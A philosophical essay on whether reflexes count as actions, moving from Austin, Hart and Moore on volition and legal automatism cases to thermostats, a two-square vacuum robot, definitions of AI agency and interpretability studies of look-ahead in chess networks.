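The theory behind the rule comes largely from the English jurist John Austin (1790–1859), not the J. L. Austin who wrote about excuses. In his *Lectures on Jurisprudence*, John Austin held that certain bodily movements immediately follow a person's desire for them. He called these desires volitions and said that only the movements they produce are acts, properly speaking, and that everything afterwards is a consequence. On this view, when someone shoots a man on purpose, the act is bending a finger, and the gunshot and the man's death are consequences. Oliver Wendell Holmes took a similar view in *The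 Common Law* (1881), where he wrote that a spasm is not an act because an act requires the person to will the muscles to contract.

Austin's theory is a version of the strong volition claim, which holds that every action contains or is caused by an act of will. It suited Ryan's defence because it focuses on the finger's movement, the one part of the robbery that Ryan could deny having willed. The trial judge in Koani's case reasoned similarly when she singled out the squeezing of a trigger.

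### Hart's objections

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart attacked the theory in "Acts of Will and Responsibility" (1960), objecting that people hardly ever desire to contract their muscles. A gymnast may do so when an instructor tells her to tense her upper arm, but someone who shuts a door wants to shut it and may not know which muscles this takes. Gummow and Hayne cited this objection in Murray's case when they refused to reduce the shooting to the movement of a finger.

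Hart also pointed out that people can be guilty because of what they fail to do. Suppose a railway worker fails to close the gates at a level crossing and a train hits a car. If he was reading a newspaper, he may be guilty of a crime, but if he had suddenly fainted, he is not. He made no relevant movement in either case, so the difference cannot be that he willed a movement in only one. Taylor and Owen faced the same issue when they counted Ryan's failure to apply the safety catch among the causes of death.

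Hart proposed that a movement is involuntary if it is not required for anything the person believes they are doing. A man having a convulsion may know that his arm is thrashing, but the thrashing is not part of anything he believes he is doing. An omission is involuntary if the person is unable to do what the law requires, for example because he has fainted.

Hart's test explains the convulsion without mentioning a volition. It also helps Ryan more than the judges who cited Hart helped Murray. Ryan believed he was threatening Taylor and tying him up, and neither required him to press the trigger. So if his story was true, pressing the trigger was involuntary by Hart's test, although pointing the gun was voluntary.

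However, the test seems too strict about habits. The man who goes into the bathroom for nail scissors and finds himself brushing his teeth thought he was fetching scissors, which does not require brushing his teeth. Under Hart's test, the brushing is involuntary until he notices it, although it is more natural to say that he brushed his teeth by mistake.

### Moore's volitions

Michael Moore, an American legal philosopher, defended a revised version of Austin's theory in *Act and Crime* (1993). In his view, a volition is a kind of intention. A person who intends to go to the barber's must at some point intend the particular movements that will get them there. Volitions are these last intentions, which are directed at the simplest movements the person knows how to make. This largely answers Hart's point about muscles, because most people know how to bend a finger even if they do not know how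 to contract a particular muscle. Moore regards omissions as the absence of an act and treats punishment for them as an exception to the rule.

Moore gives two main reasons for believing in volitions. He thinks something must distinguish raising an arm from the arm merely going up, and that beliefs and desires cannot. He also thinks people always have conflicting desires, so something has to settle the conflict before they can move.

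The philosopher Robert Audi replied to Moore in *Volition, Intention, and Responsibility*, part of a 1994 symposium in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review*. He agrees that beliefs and desires need some event to trigger them, since a person can want something for years without acting on it. But he doubts that volitions settle conflicts. If someone is torn between two desires and forms a volition to act on one, we still need to know why they formed that volition and not the other. Perhaps they thought of a new consideration that made one desire stronger. In that case, the new thought resolved the conflict, and the volition was at most a result.

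Audi also argues that many other events can trigger an action. In one of his examples, Mary wants to drop a key down a stairwell to someone waiting below. The key swings on its tag, and seeing it come to rest above the person's hands is enough to make her let go. He also mentions the sudden thought that the coffee is about to burn, and the moment when the wish to go home outweighs the inertia of someone lingering in an office chair. A volition might occur in such cases, but he sees no need for one.

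In both Mary's case and Ryan's, something they saw or felt set off a movement of the fingers, and perhaps neither had time for a further decision. Audi suggests that in cases like Mary's, what sets off the movement explains when the person acts, while their motives explain why. Mary let go because she wanted the person below to have the key. If Ryan was merely startled, Taylor's movement explains when Ryan's finger pressed the trigger, but nothing Ryan wanted explains why. This difference gives us a reason to call Mary's release an action and Ryan's press a reflex without saying that only Mary had a volition.

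Moore could reply that Mary willed the release without noticing. He makes a similar claim about skills. A beginner at the piano has to attend to each finger movement, and Moore thinks it reasonable to suppose that the same mental states go on causing the movements after the player has stopped noticing them. Audi compares learning a skill to draining a waterlogged yard. Someone needs a shovel to dig the trenches, but afterwards the water runs through them without it. Practice may leave behind a habit that needs only a cue. The analogy shows that Moore's conclusion does not follow from how pianists learned to play, though it may still be true.

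Audi suggests that if Moore wants to keep volitions, he should describe them as tryings, because an intention is a state and a trigger has to be an event. But Audi thinks we can analyse action without mentioning volitions.

### Sleepwalkers and commuters

The rule that excludes reflexes from criminal liability may exist because reflexes are not actions, or only because it would be wrong to punish people for them.

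Some features of the law favour the first reading. A bank clerk who hands over money at gunpoint has an excuse for what she did, whereas lawyers usually say that a person having a convulsion has not performed the required act. The rule also generally applies to offences such as speeding, for which the prosecution need not prove intention or carelessness. If a driver's foot jerks down in an unforeseeable seizure, courts consider more than whether he was at fault. But the second reading can explain this too, because a person who could not have prevented a movement had no fair chance to obey the law.

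Legal vocabulary is no guide either. The Model Penal Code defines an "act" as a bodily movement "whether voluntary or involuntary", so under its definitions a convulsion is an act, though not a voluntary one. In the High Court of Australia's *Joyce v. The Queen* (1970), a man who said he could not remember stabbing a woman questioned whether the stabbings were "relevantly his acts", meaning acts for which he could be criminally responsible. The law also sometimes uses "will" to cover more than movement. In the same court's *Timbu Kolian v R* (1968), a man had aimed a blow at his wife with a stick in the dark and killed a baby he had no reason to suspect was in her arms. The issues included whether his act was independent of his will, although he had willed the swing of the stick.

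Sleepwalking separates the two readings more clearly. In 1987 a Canadian, Kenneth Parks, drove about 23 kilometres to the home of his wife's parents, killed her mother and seriously injured her father. He argued that he had been asleep throughout. The jury acquitted him, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal in *R v Parks* (1992). If he was asleep, it seems right not to punish him. But if we infer that he did nothing, we have to say nobody drove the car, even though someone had to steer it and find the house.

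Parks's values and his affection for his wife's parents apparently had no chance to restrain him, so one might say that only part of him acted, as in the headless frog. This is a good reason to deny that he was responsible, but a less convincing reason to deny that he drove. He used his eyes, his whole body and his memory of the route, whereas the frog wiped a spot on its skin.

The opposite case is a commuter who means to drive to the shops on Saturday but takes the turning to her office out of habit and goes through a red light while thinking about dinner. She never decided to take that turning and felt no act of will, yet no court would treat the drive as automatism. The Model Penal Code's mention of habitual determination covers her. Gummow and Hayne take the same view of an experienced shooter who loads a gun without thinking, and of a trained marksman who fires as soon as he sees a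 threat.

The commuter and the sleepwalker both control a car without consciously deciding what to do, but the court treats them differently because the commuter is awake and could have paid attention. According to the Judicial Commission of NSW's *Automatism*, courts presume that a person who was apparently conscious willed the act, and the defendant must point to evidence that suggests otherwise. Courts therefore do not normally search for a volition. In Murray's case, Kirby noted that scholars have called the law's picture of mind and body mechanistic, but he applied it because the code required it, without asking whether psychology or philosophy supports it.

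So the law's practice is weak evidence that reflexes are not actions. The movements themselves are better evidence. If something startled Ryan, his finger would presumably have closed no matter what he was holding, and nothing he was trying to do guided it. The strong volition claim implies that such a reflex is not an action, but so do Hart's test and the view that an action is movement the agent guides, neither of which requires an act of will.

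The practice does not support the weak volition claim, that only a being able to will can act, either. Ryan, Parks and the commuter all had that ability, even if Parks could not use it while he slept. Modern courts do not try dogs, perhaps because dogs cannot understand the law or choose to obey it. That is a good reason not to punish a dog for biting the postman, but biting him is still something the dog did.

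## A thermostat and a cleaning robot

Unlike a dog that bites the postman, a thermostat presumably wants nothing. Few people would say it has a will, yet computer scientists often call it an agent. If a thermostat does things in the same sense that a spider walks, then something incapable of willing can act, and the weak volition claim is false. The reflex claim would also be true, because the present temperature determines everything the simplest thermostats do.

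### What computer scientists call an agent

In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of the leading textbook on artificial intelligence, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A person perceives with eyes and ears and acts with hands and legs, while a robot may use cameras and motors. The definition is so broad that course slides based on the book, also titled *Intelligent Agents* (2010), list thermostats as agents alongside humans and robots.

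Russell and Norvig's definition does not explain what acting is, because it uses the word "acting". Another textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, has an even shorter definition, that an agent is something that acts in an environment. Russell and Norvig regard the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and everything else. One could treat a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after someone enters "2 + 2 =", but they think this would hardly help anyone understand it. So a thermostat can fit their definition without acting in the sense that interests philosophers.

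Russell and Norvig rank agent programs by sophistication. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) illustrates the ranking with household devices and a robot taxi.

| Kind of agent | How the program selects an action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reflex | Applies fixed rules to the current input | A thermostat that turns on the heat below a set temperature |
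| Model-based reflex | Also keeps track of things it cannot currently sense | A robot vacuum cleaner that records where it has been |
| Goal-based | Checks whether possible actions would achieve a goal | A robot taxi that searches for a route that arrives on time |
| Utility-based | Scores the possible outcomes and takes the action with the best expected score | A robot taxi that weighs time, cost and comfort |

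Any of these programs can also learn. Only goal-based and utility-based agents plan, meaning they represent the possible consequences of actions and compare them. Model-based reflex agents use memory despite their name, so the reflex claim applies to simple reflex agents.

Russell and Norvig think people follow fixed rules too. Drivers learn to brake when the car in front brakes, and everyone is born with a tendency to blink when something approaches the eye. But the driver's rule applies only while she is driving, and a simple reflex agent with only the braking rule has nothing that corresponds to her journey.

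### Two squares and three rules

Russell and Norvig's main example of a simple reflex agent is a robot vacuum cleaner in a world with only two squares, A on the left and B on the right. The robot senses which square it is in and whether that square is dirty. It follows three rules.

1. If the square is dirty, suck up the dirt.
2. If the square is clean and is A, move right.
3. If the square is clean and is B, move left.

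If both squares are dirty and the robot starts in A, it sucks, moves right and sucks again, so both are clean after three steps. Suppose clean squares stay clean and the robot earns a point for each clean square at each of 1,000 steps. Russell and Norvig claim that no other program could then be expected to do better. However, the robot keeps moving between the two clean squares until time runs out. If it lost a point for each move, it would do better to stop, but it keeps no record that the other square is clean.

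Now suppose the location sensor breaks. The course slides *CS143* use a missing location sensor to illustrate that simple reflex agents work only when the current input is enough to determine the right action. The robot now senses only "dirty" or "clean", so it must respond to every clean square in the same way. If it responds by moving left, a robot that starts in A pushes against the wall for ever and never cleans B. If it responds by moving right, a robot that starts in B gets stuck in the same way and never cleans A.

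A coin flip solves the problem. If the robot moves left on heads and right on tails, each move has a one in two chance of taking it to the other square. The average number of moves it needs is

1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/8 + … = 2

and the chance that it is still in the same square after ten moves is less than one in a thousand. A little memory works even better. A robot that records only its last move can alternate between right and left, which takes it to the other square on the first or second move.

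The coin-flipping robot does not guess where the other square is. A guess is an answer that could be right or wrong, and the robot has no such estimate of its location, only a rule to flip a coin. It is more like the shopper who picks one of several identical cans, whom Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser compared to a chance device.

A different robot would be a better candidate for guessing. Suppose its wheels slip one time in four, leaving it where it was. After it tries to move left, there is at least a 75% chance that it is in A. If the program calculates this, stores "A" as the robot's most likely location and moves right for that reason, the stored "A" plays the same part as "Lisbon" did for the quiz contestant. It can be wrong, and it is the better of the two answers given what the robot has recorded.

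The coin-flipping robot can respond to the same input in different ways, so it is not purely reflexive. Yet the coin hardly makes it more of an agent than it was when the location sensor worked. The coin helps the robot as random tumbles help a bacterium, by getting it out of a place where it would otherwise be stuck.

### A table that copies a planner

Someone watching the three-rule robot cannot tell whether it is planning. A program that worked out the consequences of each move could make the same moves, because in such a simple world the best action depends only on the current input.

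In a more complicated world, a planner may respond differently to the same input at different times, for example by stopping once it has cleaned both squares. An observer could then tell that the robot wasn't following fixed rules based only on its current input. But the observer still couldn't be sure it was planning, because a programmer could replace the planner with a table that lists an action for each sequence of inputs.

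1. List every sequence of inputs that the robot could receive in its first ten steps.
2. Run the planner on each sequence and write down what it does next.
3. Install a program that records the robot's inputs, finds the matching sequence in the table and carries out the action listed beside it.

If the planner is deterministic and always starts in the same state, its next action depends only on the inputs so far. The table therefore produces exactly the same behaviour for ten steps, whatever happens to the robot. There are four possible inputs at each step, since the robot can be in either square and the square can be clean or dirty. That makes 4 sequences of one input, 16 of two inputs and so on, and the table needs

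4 + 4² + 4³ + … + 4¹⁰ = 1,398,100 entries.

The three rules, by contrast, amount to a table with four entries, one for each input. To use the large table, the robot needs a record of everything it has sensed since it started, and the same current input can lead to different actions. A robot that uses the large table is therefore not a simple reflex agent, and showing that it acts would not establish the reflex claim. But looking up an entry is not planning either, since the program never represents a possible consequence.

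The philosopher Ned Block used a much larger table in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to argue that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the process that produces it. He imagined a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of that length. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and types the next line. It would pass any test based on such conversations, but Block thought it was no more intelligent than a toaster, and that the only intelligence it showed was its programmers'.

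Many people reply that such tables are impossibly large. Russell and Norvig calculate that driving a taxi for an hour with a single camera would take a table whose number of entries has more than 200 billion digits. Even a table for chess would need at least 10¹⁵⁰ entries, while the observable universe contains fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms. Adlam and colleagues infer that anything that does well in a complicated environment must represent how its actions affect what happens, for example that rain makes walking a worse choice.

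This is a good reason to think that a real robot taxi contains something more compact than a table. But it doesn't refute Block, who claimed only that his machine was conceivable. It also doesn't apply to the vacuum cleaner. The robot has four options at each step, including doing nothing, so each entry takes two bits. The whole table would fit into about 350 kilobytes, less than many phone photographs take up.

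Another reply is that somebody has to fill in the table. Here the programmer did so by running a planner, so deliberation took place earlier and somewhere else. This explains why the entries are good, and it supports Block's view that the intelligence belongs to whoever made the table. But it does not follow that the robot does nothing, since a waiter who follows the manager's seating plan still shows the guests to their tables.

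Block was writing about intelligence, and agency may be different. If an action is movement that an agent guides, the robot with the lookup table is as good a candidate for an agent as the robot with the planner. If someone carries it from A to B, its input changes, and the table supplies the same correction the planner would have made. But someone who thinks that acting requires deliberation must say that only the robot with the planner acts, although nobody could tell the two apart without looking inside.

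### Would the thermostat adapt?

Daniel Dennett proposed treating something as an agent if that is a useful way to understand it. On his view, we can predict what a system will do from the laws of physics, from its design, or by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. He called this last approach the intentional stance.

We can predict when a thermostat will turn on the heating by knowing that it closes a switch below 20 degrees, so saying that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes it is colder adds little. Dennett's approach also treats the planning robot and its copy alike, because they behave identically and so attributing beliefs and desires to them helps us predict both equally well.

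Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) turn Dennett's idea into a test in *Discovering Agents*. They propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is the rule that determines what a system does, given what it has observed. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails the test, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

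Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. Cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. There is ice on the floor, so one time in four the mouse slides the opposite way to the one it chose. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. If someone starts putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time, these chances swap. A mouse that has learned about the change will now choose left. It should do the same if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually slides the wrong way. Because the mouse's choice would change with the effects of choosing, it passes the test.

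Suppose someone replaces a thermostat's heater with a device that cools the room. When the room gets cold, the thermostat switches the device on and makes the room colder. Kenton and colleagues say the thermostat is not an agent because it doesn't adapt. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooling device, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent.

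In an online discussion of *Discovering Agents*, Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Tom Everitt, a co-author, replied that evolution would have given people different reflexes in a different environment, and that a reflex therefore "reflects an agentic decision by evolution". He compared it to the thermostat, which in his view inherits its agency from its designers, and contrasted both with what he calls proper agents, which can adapt by themselves.

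The idea of inherited agency does not help to distinguish what an animal does from what happens to it. People's pupils and kidneys would also be different if they had evolved elsewhere, so if that were enough for agency, the narrowing of someone's pupils would count as agency just as much as a reflex would. Like the argument that natural selection explains an organism's behaviour, Everitt's reply explains why the system has a certain rule, but not what the system is doing when it follows it.

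Without inherited agency, the test seems too strict. Russell and Norvig describe a dung beetle that fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone takes the ball away, the beetle continues to the nest and makes the plugging movements without it. They also tell the most extreme version of the *Sphex* story, so this one may deserve some caution. If the story is true, the beetle doesn't adapt when its movements stop having their usual effect, yet it still walks to the nest under its own power. Kenton and colleagues describe adaptation as a test for goal-directed influence, or whether a system is trying to affect something. The test may work well for that purpose even if it excludes animals that act rigidly.

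Another problem is that the result depends on how researchers describe the system they are testing. Kenton and colleagues use "mechanism variables" for things such as the mouse's decision rule and how slippery the ice is. Their procedure can find an agent when the description includes these variables and none when the same situation is described without them, as *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) shows with an example that has the same structure as the mouse's. Everitt thinks that repeating the same situation many times provides a natural way to decide what belongs among the mechanisms, but someone must first decide what to measure.

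### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every test of agency depends on choices of this kind. They call a set of such choices a reference frame and argue that something can be an agent only relative to a frame. They start with four conditions for agency, based largely on Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for minimal agency, and argue that each depends on such a choice.

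- *Boundary*: we can draw the boundary of a thermostat in several ways, much as we can count a stick as part of the person holding it or as part of their surroundings.
- *Source of action*: whether a thermostat is the source of what it does depends on which variables we include in our description of the causes.
- *Goal*: a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing exactly that, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. We need some principle to dismiss these goals as meaningless.
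- *Adaptation*: a thermostat adapts if any change in its output counts as adapting. It does not adapt if only a change in its rule counts.

The last of these is especially relevant to the reflex claim. Two people may agree about everything a purely reflexive system does, even if one says it cannot adapt and the other says it adapts all the time.

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object that on this view agency would no longer be an objective feature of a system. But something can depend on a frame of reference and still be objective. Whether a passenger asleep on a train is moving depends on whether we measure her position against the carriage or the track, but once we have specified which, the answer is not up to us.

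The weak point in Abel and colleagues' argument is the claim that the choices are arbitrary. They acknowledge that they have no formal proof, and their examples show only that we have to make a choice, not that every choice is equally good. In any frame, a working thermostat changes its output when the room gets colder and the broken one does not. Attributing the same sort of goal to both leaves out the difference we wanted to understand. Similarly, if we draw a boundary around the spider and the boy who pulls its strings, we can say that this larger system moves the spider's legs, but we are no longer asking whether the spider moves them.

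### Definitions that exclude the thermostat

Other definitions are stricter. In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) complains that researchers, companies and policymakers use the word for such different things that they often misunderstand each other. Bent would reserve it for systems that have a lasting, measurable effect on their environment, pursue goals through several planned steps, and keep a record of the state of their environment between interactions. Purely reactive systems don't qualify. A thermostat warms the room, but neither it nor the robot with three rules plans or keeps records.

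Bent proposes a rule for labelling software and explicitly sets aside the philosophical concept of agency. The rule may well make research papers clearer. It would be a poor account of action, because it would imply that a garden spider is walking only if it plans its walk several steps ahead.

Adlam and colleagues require even more. On their view, an agent must be able to build a model of the world, use the model to evaluate the likely consequences of different actions, and reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility. They give the example of someone deciding whether to walk to campus. There is an 80% chance of rain. The exercise is worth 5 points and getting wet costs 10, so walking is worth −5 if it rains and 5 if it doesn't. Its expected utility is

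0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3

and the person should take the bus if that has a higher expected utility. Adlam and colleagues don't suppose that people usually do such sums, but they think that the sums roughly describe how people deliberate.

They also accept that other concepts of agency may suit other purposes. Theirs fits the person choosing between walking and the bus, but not the man who brushes his teeth by mistake, because he doesn't compare any options. They could reply that he is able to deliberate even if he didn't this time. Their definition would then resemble the weak volition claim, with deliberating in place of willing, and would have the same difficulty with wasps.

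Kagan and colleagues look for a measurable requirement. They divide systems into three classes. Class I systems respond directly to their input and have no memory. Class II systems can have memory, but the way they transform their input is fixed. Class III systems change how they transform their input as a result of what they have done. Kagan and colleagues think only Class III systems can be agents, though belonging to this class is not enough.

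They put simple reflexes and on/off thermostats in Class I. But they also say that anyone who knows how a Class I system works could calculate its input from its output, apart from some noise. This is not true of an on/off thermostat, because the heating is on whether the room is at 5 degrees or 15. They also list "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although "bang-bang" is an engineers' term for on/off control. So the scheme does not yet reliably classify even their simplest example.

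They also suggest that the responses of some patients with blindsight may belong in Class II and may not be actions. This suggestion seems to confuse a pathway in the brain with the person. The visual pathway that helped D.B. guess correctly may transform signals in a fixed way, but D.B. gave his answers because the experimenters asked him to.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) better explains what the thermostat lacks. In the 1940s, the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, argued that a system can be directed towards a goal if it senses the gap between the current state and a target and acts to reduce it, as a thermostat does. Ferreira points out that such feedback explains how a system keeps to a target but not how one target comes to matter more than another, or when the system should do nothing. A clerk may file letters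 by date only because her boss told her to, but she will stop if the fire alarm rings. Someone else also chose the thermostat's one target, but nothing can give the thermostat a reason to abandon it.

This large difference may be in how much a system can do rather than in whether it does anything. Ferreira's minimum for agency also includes the ability to judge what matters in a situation, which suits the personal assistants the theory is about better than it suits spiders.

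### When reflexes fit together

Planning may not be necessary for pursuing a goal. The online essay *Agency and Coherence* describes an imaginary population of simple, self-copying things with random reflexes. Each reflex changes one kind of situation into another. In some individuals, the reflexes undo each other's changes, turning situation X into Y, Y into Z and Z back into X. In others, the reflexes never lead back to an earlier situation, so these individuals reach certain situations more reliably. If such a situation helps them to reproduce, natural selection will favour sets of reflexes that lead there, even though no individual represents that situation as a goal.

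A commenter objects that coherence may slow an individual down too much. Suppose one individual never makes a mistake, and another makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but is 1% faster. The faster one still has a better than even chance of completing a chain of up to 68 steps without a mistake, and if it does, it finishes first. So selection may favour reflexes that fit together only roughly, as one would expect of real animals.

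The cleaning robot's three rules fit together as long as there is dirt, since no rule undoes the cleaning. Once both squares are clean, moving left just undoes moving right. This explains why the robot seems to pursue a clean floor and then seems to pursue nothing. But coherence is not enough for a goal. A river flows consistently downhill, yet it is not trying to reach the sea. Unlike the river, the replicators have their reflexes because of where those reflexes lead. The same is true of the robot, with a designer in place of natural selection.

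### A controller that tunes itself

The robot's designer chose its rules. Perhaps the robot would have something like a will if it had chosen them itself. The 2026 LessWrong post *Explaining Volition Without Resorting to Free Will* defends a similar view. According to the post, making a choice just means following a function from information to actions, so a computer makes a choice when it decides which task to run next. People differ from computers because they can modify their own choice functions, for example after a bad outcome. Over time, a person's choice function comes to depend mostly on changes it has made to itself, which is why people feel that their choices are their own.

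A commenter asked about a controller that balances a pole on its end. Such a controller typically tracks how far the pole is leaning, how much it has leaned over time, and how fast the lean is changing. It multiplies each quantity by a number and adds the results to determine how hard to push. Engineers usually choose these numbers, but a controller can also adjust them itself until the pole stays up. The commenter wanted to know whether the post's author was comfortable saying that such a system had volition.

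The author replied that "volition" in the post mostly meant making choices, and that the controller does choose which way to push. It owns its choices more than a controller tuned by a human does, but less than a person does, because people can change how they learn and the controller cannot change how it tunes itself.

If volition is just following a function from information to actions, a thermostat has it too. The strong volition claim becomes trivially true of anything that responds to its surroundings, but it no longer means what Reid and Prichard meant. Someone who wonders whether a wasp has a will is asking about more than whether her behaviour depends on what she senses.

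The idea that systems own their choices to different degrees is more useful. It resembles Räz's view that an agent must have learned how to do what it does. Russell and Norvig similarly say that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge, but they still call such a system an agent. People do not choose the abilities they start learning with, so self-modification cannot be what makes a child's first movements her own.

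Unlike the thermostat, the self-tuning controller can adapt when its actions start to have different effects. If someone reverses the wires of the motor, so that every push goes the wrong way, an ordinary controller will make the pole fall faster. A self-tuning one can recover if its method allows it to try negative numbers. It therefore seems to pass the test that Kenton and colleagues propose, without any help from its designers. If passing the test is enough for agency, the controller is a counterexample to the weak volition claim, since it has no cares or desires and cannot step back from its instructions. It doesn't support the reflex claim, however, because it responds differently to the same lean as it tunes itself.

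A defender of the weak claim will probably say that the controller has no purpose of its own. An engineer wants the pole to stay up, but nothing bad happens to the controller if the pole falls, whereas a bacterium that stops finding food will die. This is a reasonable doubt about the controller and an even stronger one about the thermostat. But a wasp hunts for the benefit of her larvae, even though hunting may shorten her own life. The defender therefore has to explain why natural selection can give a wasp a purpose of her own, but an engineer can never give a machine one.

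## A chess network and a language model

An engineer wrote the cleaning robot's three rules, and anyone can read them, but nobody writes the rules of a neural network. It is a long calculation arranged in layers, each of which turns one set of numbers into another. Training adjusts millions or billions of settings in these layers until the results are good, and afterwards the settings usually stay fixed. An input then passes through the layers once to produce an output, and the same input always gives the same output.

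Such a network looks like a simple reflex agent with a very complicated rule. If it acts, the reflex claim seems true, because its present stimulus determines every response. But researchers who have looked inside such networks have found something that resembles planning, which people usually contrast with reflexes.

### Chess without search

Conventional chess programs search by trying out a move, the opponent's replies and their own answers to those replies, then comparing the positions they reach. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, a 2024 paper by Anian Ruoss and colleagues, describes a program that plays without searching. They used Stockfish, a strong conventional program, to evaluate positions from ten million games, and trained a network to predict its evaluations. The network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest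 estimate. The program reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which few human players achieve.

The network had some weaknesses one would expect of a system without memory. It could not tell that a position was occurring for the third time, which allows a player to claim a draw. When nearly every move was winning, it sometimes moved from one winning position to another without finishing the game.

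To play this well, the network might have learned a huge number of rules of thumb, for example that it is usually good to attack two pieces at once with a knight. Or it might have learned to work out what will happen after a move, as Stockfish does, but within a single pass.

### A rook that has not moved yet

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for the second possibility in Leela Chess Zero. Leela normally combines a network with a search, but they studied only the network, which takes a position and gives a probability for each legal move.

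In one of the puzzles, White's only winning move puts a knight on g6, where a pawn must capture it. White's rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate. Someone who considers only the first move sees White losing a knight for nothing. If the network looks ahead, it should internally represent the rook's move to h4 before recommending the knight move.

Leela's network keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could use a method called activation patching to test whether the numbers for h4 mattered.

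1. Run the network on the puzzle and note the probability of the winning move.
2. Change the puzzle slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that the network prefers a different move.
3. Run the network on the changed puzzle and record its internal numbers.
4. Run it on the original puzzle again, but replace the numbers for one square in one layer with those from the changed puzzle.
5. See how far the probability of the winning move falls.

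If it falls a lot, the replaced numbers carried information that the network needed. Jenner and colleagues chose changes that made little difference to a weaker version of the network, so that the test would detect more than simple rules of thumb. They used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network could solve but the weaker version could not.

They measured the effect in log odds, which are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a probability *p*. A probability of 50% has log odds of 0. Replacing the numbers for the square where the player's *next* move would land, such as h4 in the example, lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average in one of the later layers. A move that had a probability of 50% would then have

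1/(1 + e^1.88) = 0.13

or 13%. The two other squares that matter for obvious reasons are the one where the first move lands and the one the researchers changed. Of the remaining 61, even the most sensitive square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take 50% to about 37%.

The researchers also found a route by which this information reaches the first move. Within the network's layers, about 1.5 million weights per pass determine how much information each square takes from every other square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting to zero the single weight that controlled what the first move's square took from the square of the player's next move lowered the log odds by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. A simple program could also read the player's next move from the network's internal numbers with 92% accuracy. This would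 be weaker evidence on its own, because a network can contain information that it never uses.

These puzzles are unusual positions. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because the player has sacrificed a piece there. The effects were weaker in the rest, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position. A network could also represent the best continuation without comparing it with others. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the same network considers several possible sequences and can process information up to seven moves ahead, though how much it does so varies greatly with the position.

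### Solutions that disappear in the last layers

Even when the network looks ahead, it may not recommend the move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) skipped the remaining layers of Leela's network at different points to see which move it would have recommended. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first partway through the calculation, but another move replaced it by the end.

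They collected 8,648 such puzzles. In 87% of them the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network finally recommended a quiet move. The tests for look-ahead gave much the same results as in puzzles the network solved, though the effects were somewhat smaller. The network has a second output, which estimates who is winning. In 97% of these puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the recommended one.

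Sandmann and colleagues found that the later layers increasingly favour safe play over aggression. When they altered the internal numbers to counteract this preference, the network solved 72% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. So the preference seems to have overridden the result of looking ahead. The preference is probably useful in ordinary games, where giving away a knight is usually a mistake.

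Nothing in the experiment suggests that fear kept the network from playing the sacrifice. The case bears on Moore's argument that people need volitions to settle conflicts between their desires. In the network, two influences favour different moves, and the sums in the last layers determine which prevails. Few people would call this an act of will. Moore could reply that the case is irrelevant to ours because the network has no desires and performs no actions. But it shows that a system can settle a conflict between tendencies without anything that looks like a volition.

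### Fixed responses that involve looking ahead

Leela's network is purely reflexive in the sense of the reflex claim if the program always plays the most probable move. But reflexes are also supposed to involve no deliberation, and the network represents at least some consequences of its moves and uses those consequences to select a move. If Cruz is right about the alternative sequences, the network comes close to planning.

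So a fixed response can still involve thinking. The cleaning robot's large lookup table is the reverse case, because its responses depend on the past but it does not plan. Someone who thinks agency requires planning therefore has no reason to reject the reflex claim outright. They would have to ask what happens between the stimulus and the response.

This removes an objection to the reflex claim but does not prove the claim, because the chess network may not really act. If the opponent makes an unexpected move, the network recommends a suitable reply, which is a kind of correction. But if the opponent secretly swaps two pieces, the network just receives a different position, and if someone tips the board over, it does nothing. It is a borderline case because it can guide a game only while somebody else keeps the game going. A bacterium is borderline for the opposite reason, since it does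 its own swimming but can adjust far less.

### Is predicting the next word guessing?

A language model is a network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each word that could come next. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or parts of words.) During training, it predicts each next word in text that people have written. Each prediction is usually scored as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, so a lower score is better. If a text says that the capital of Portugal is Lisbon, a model that gave "Lisbon" a probability of 90% scores 0.11 for that word, and one that gave it 1% scores 4.61. Training changes the network's settings slightly to lower such scores.

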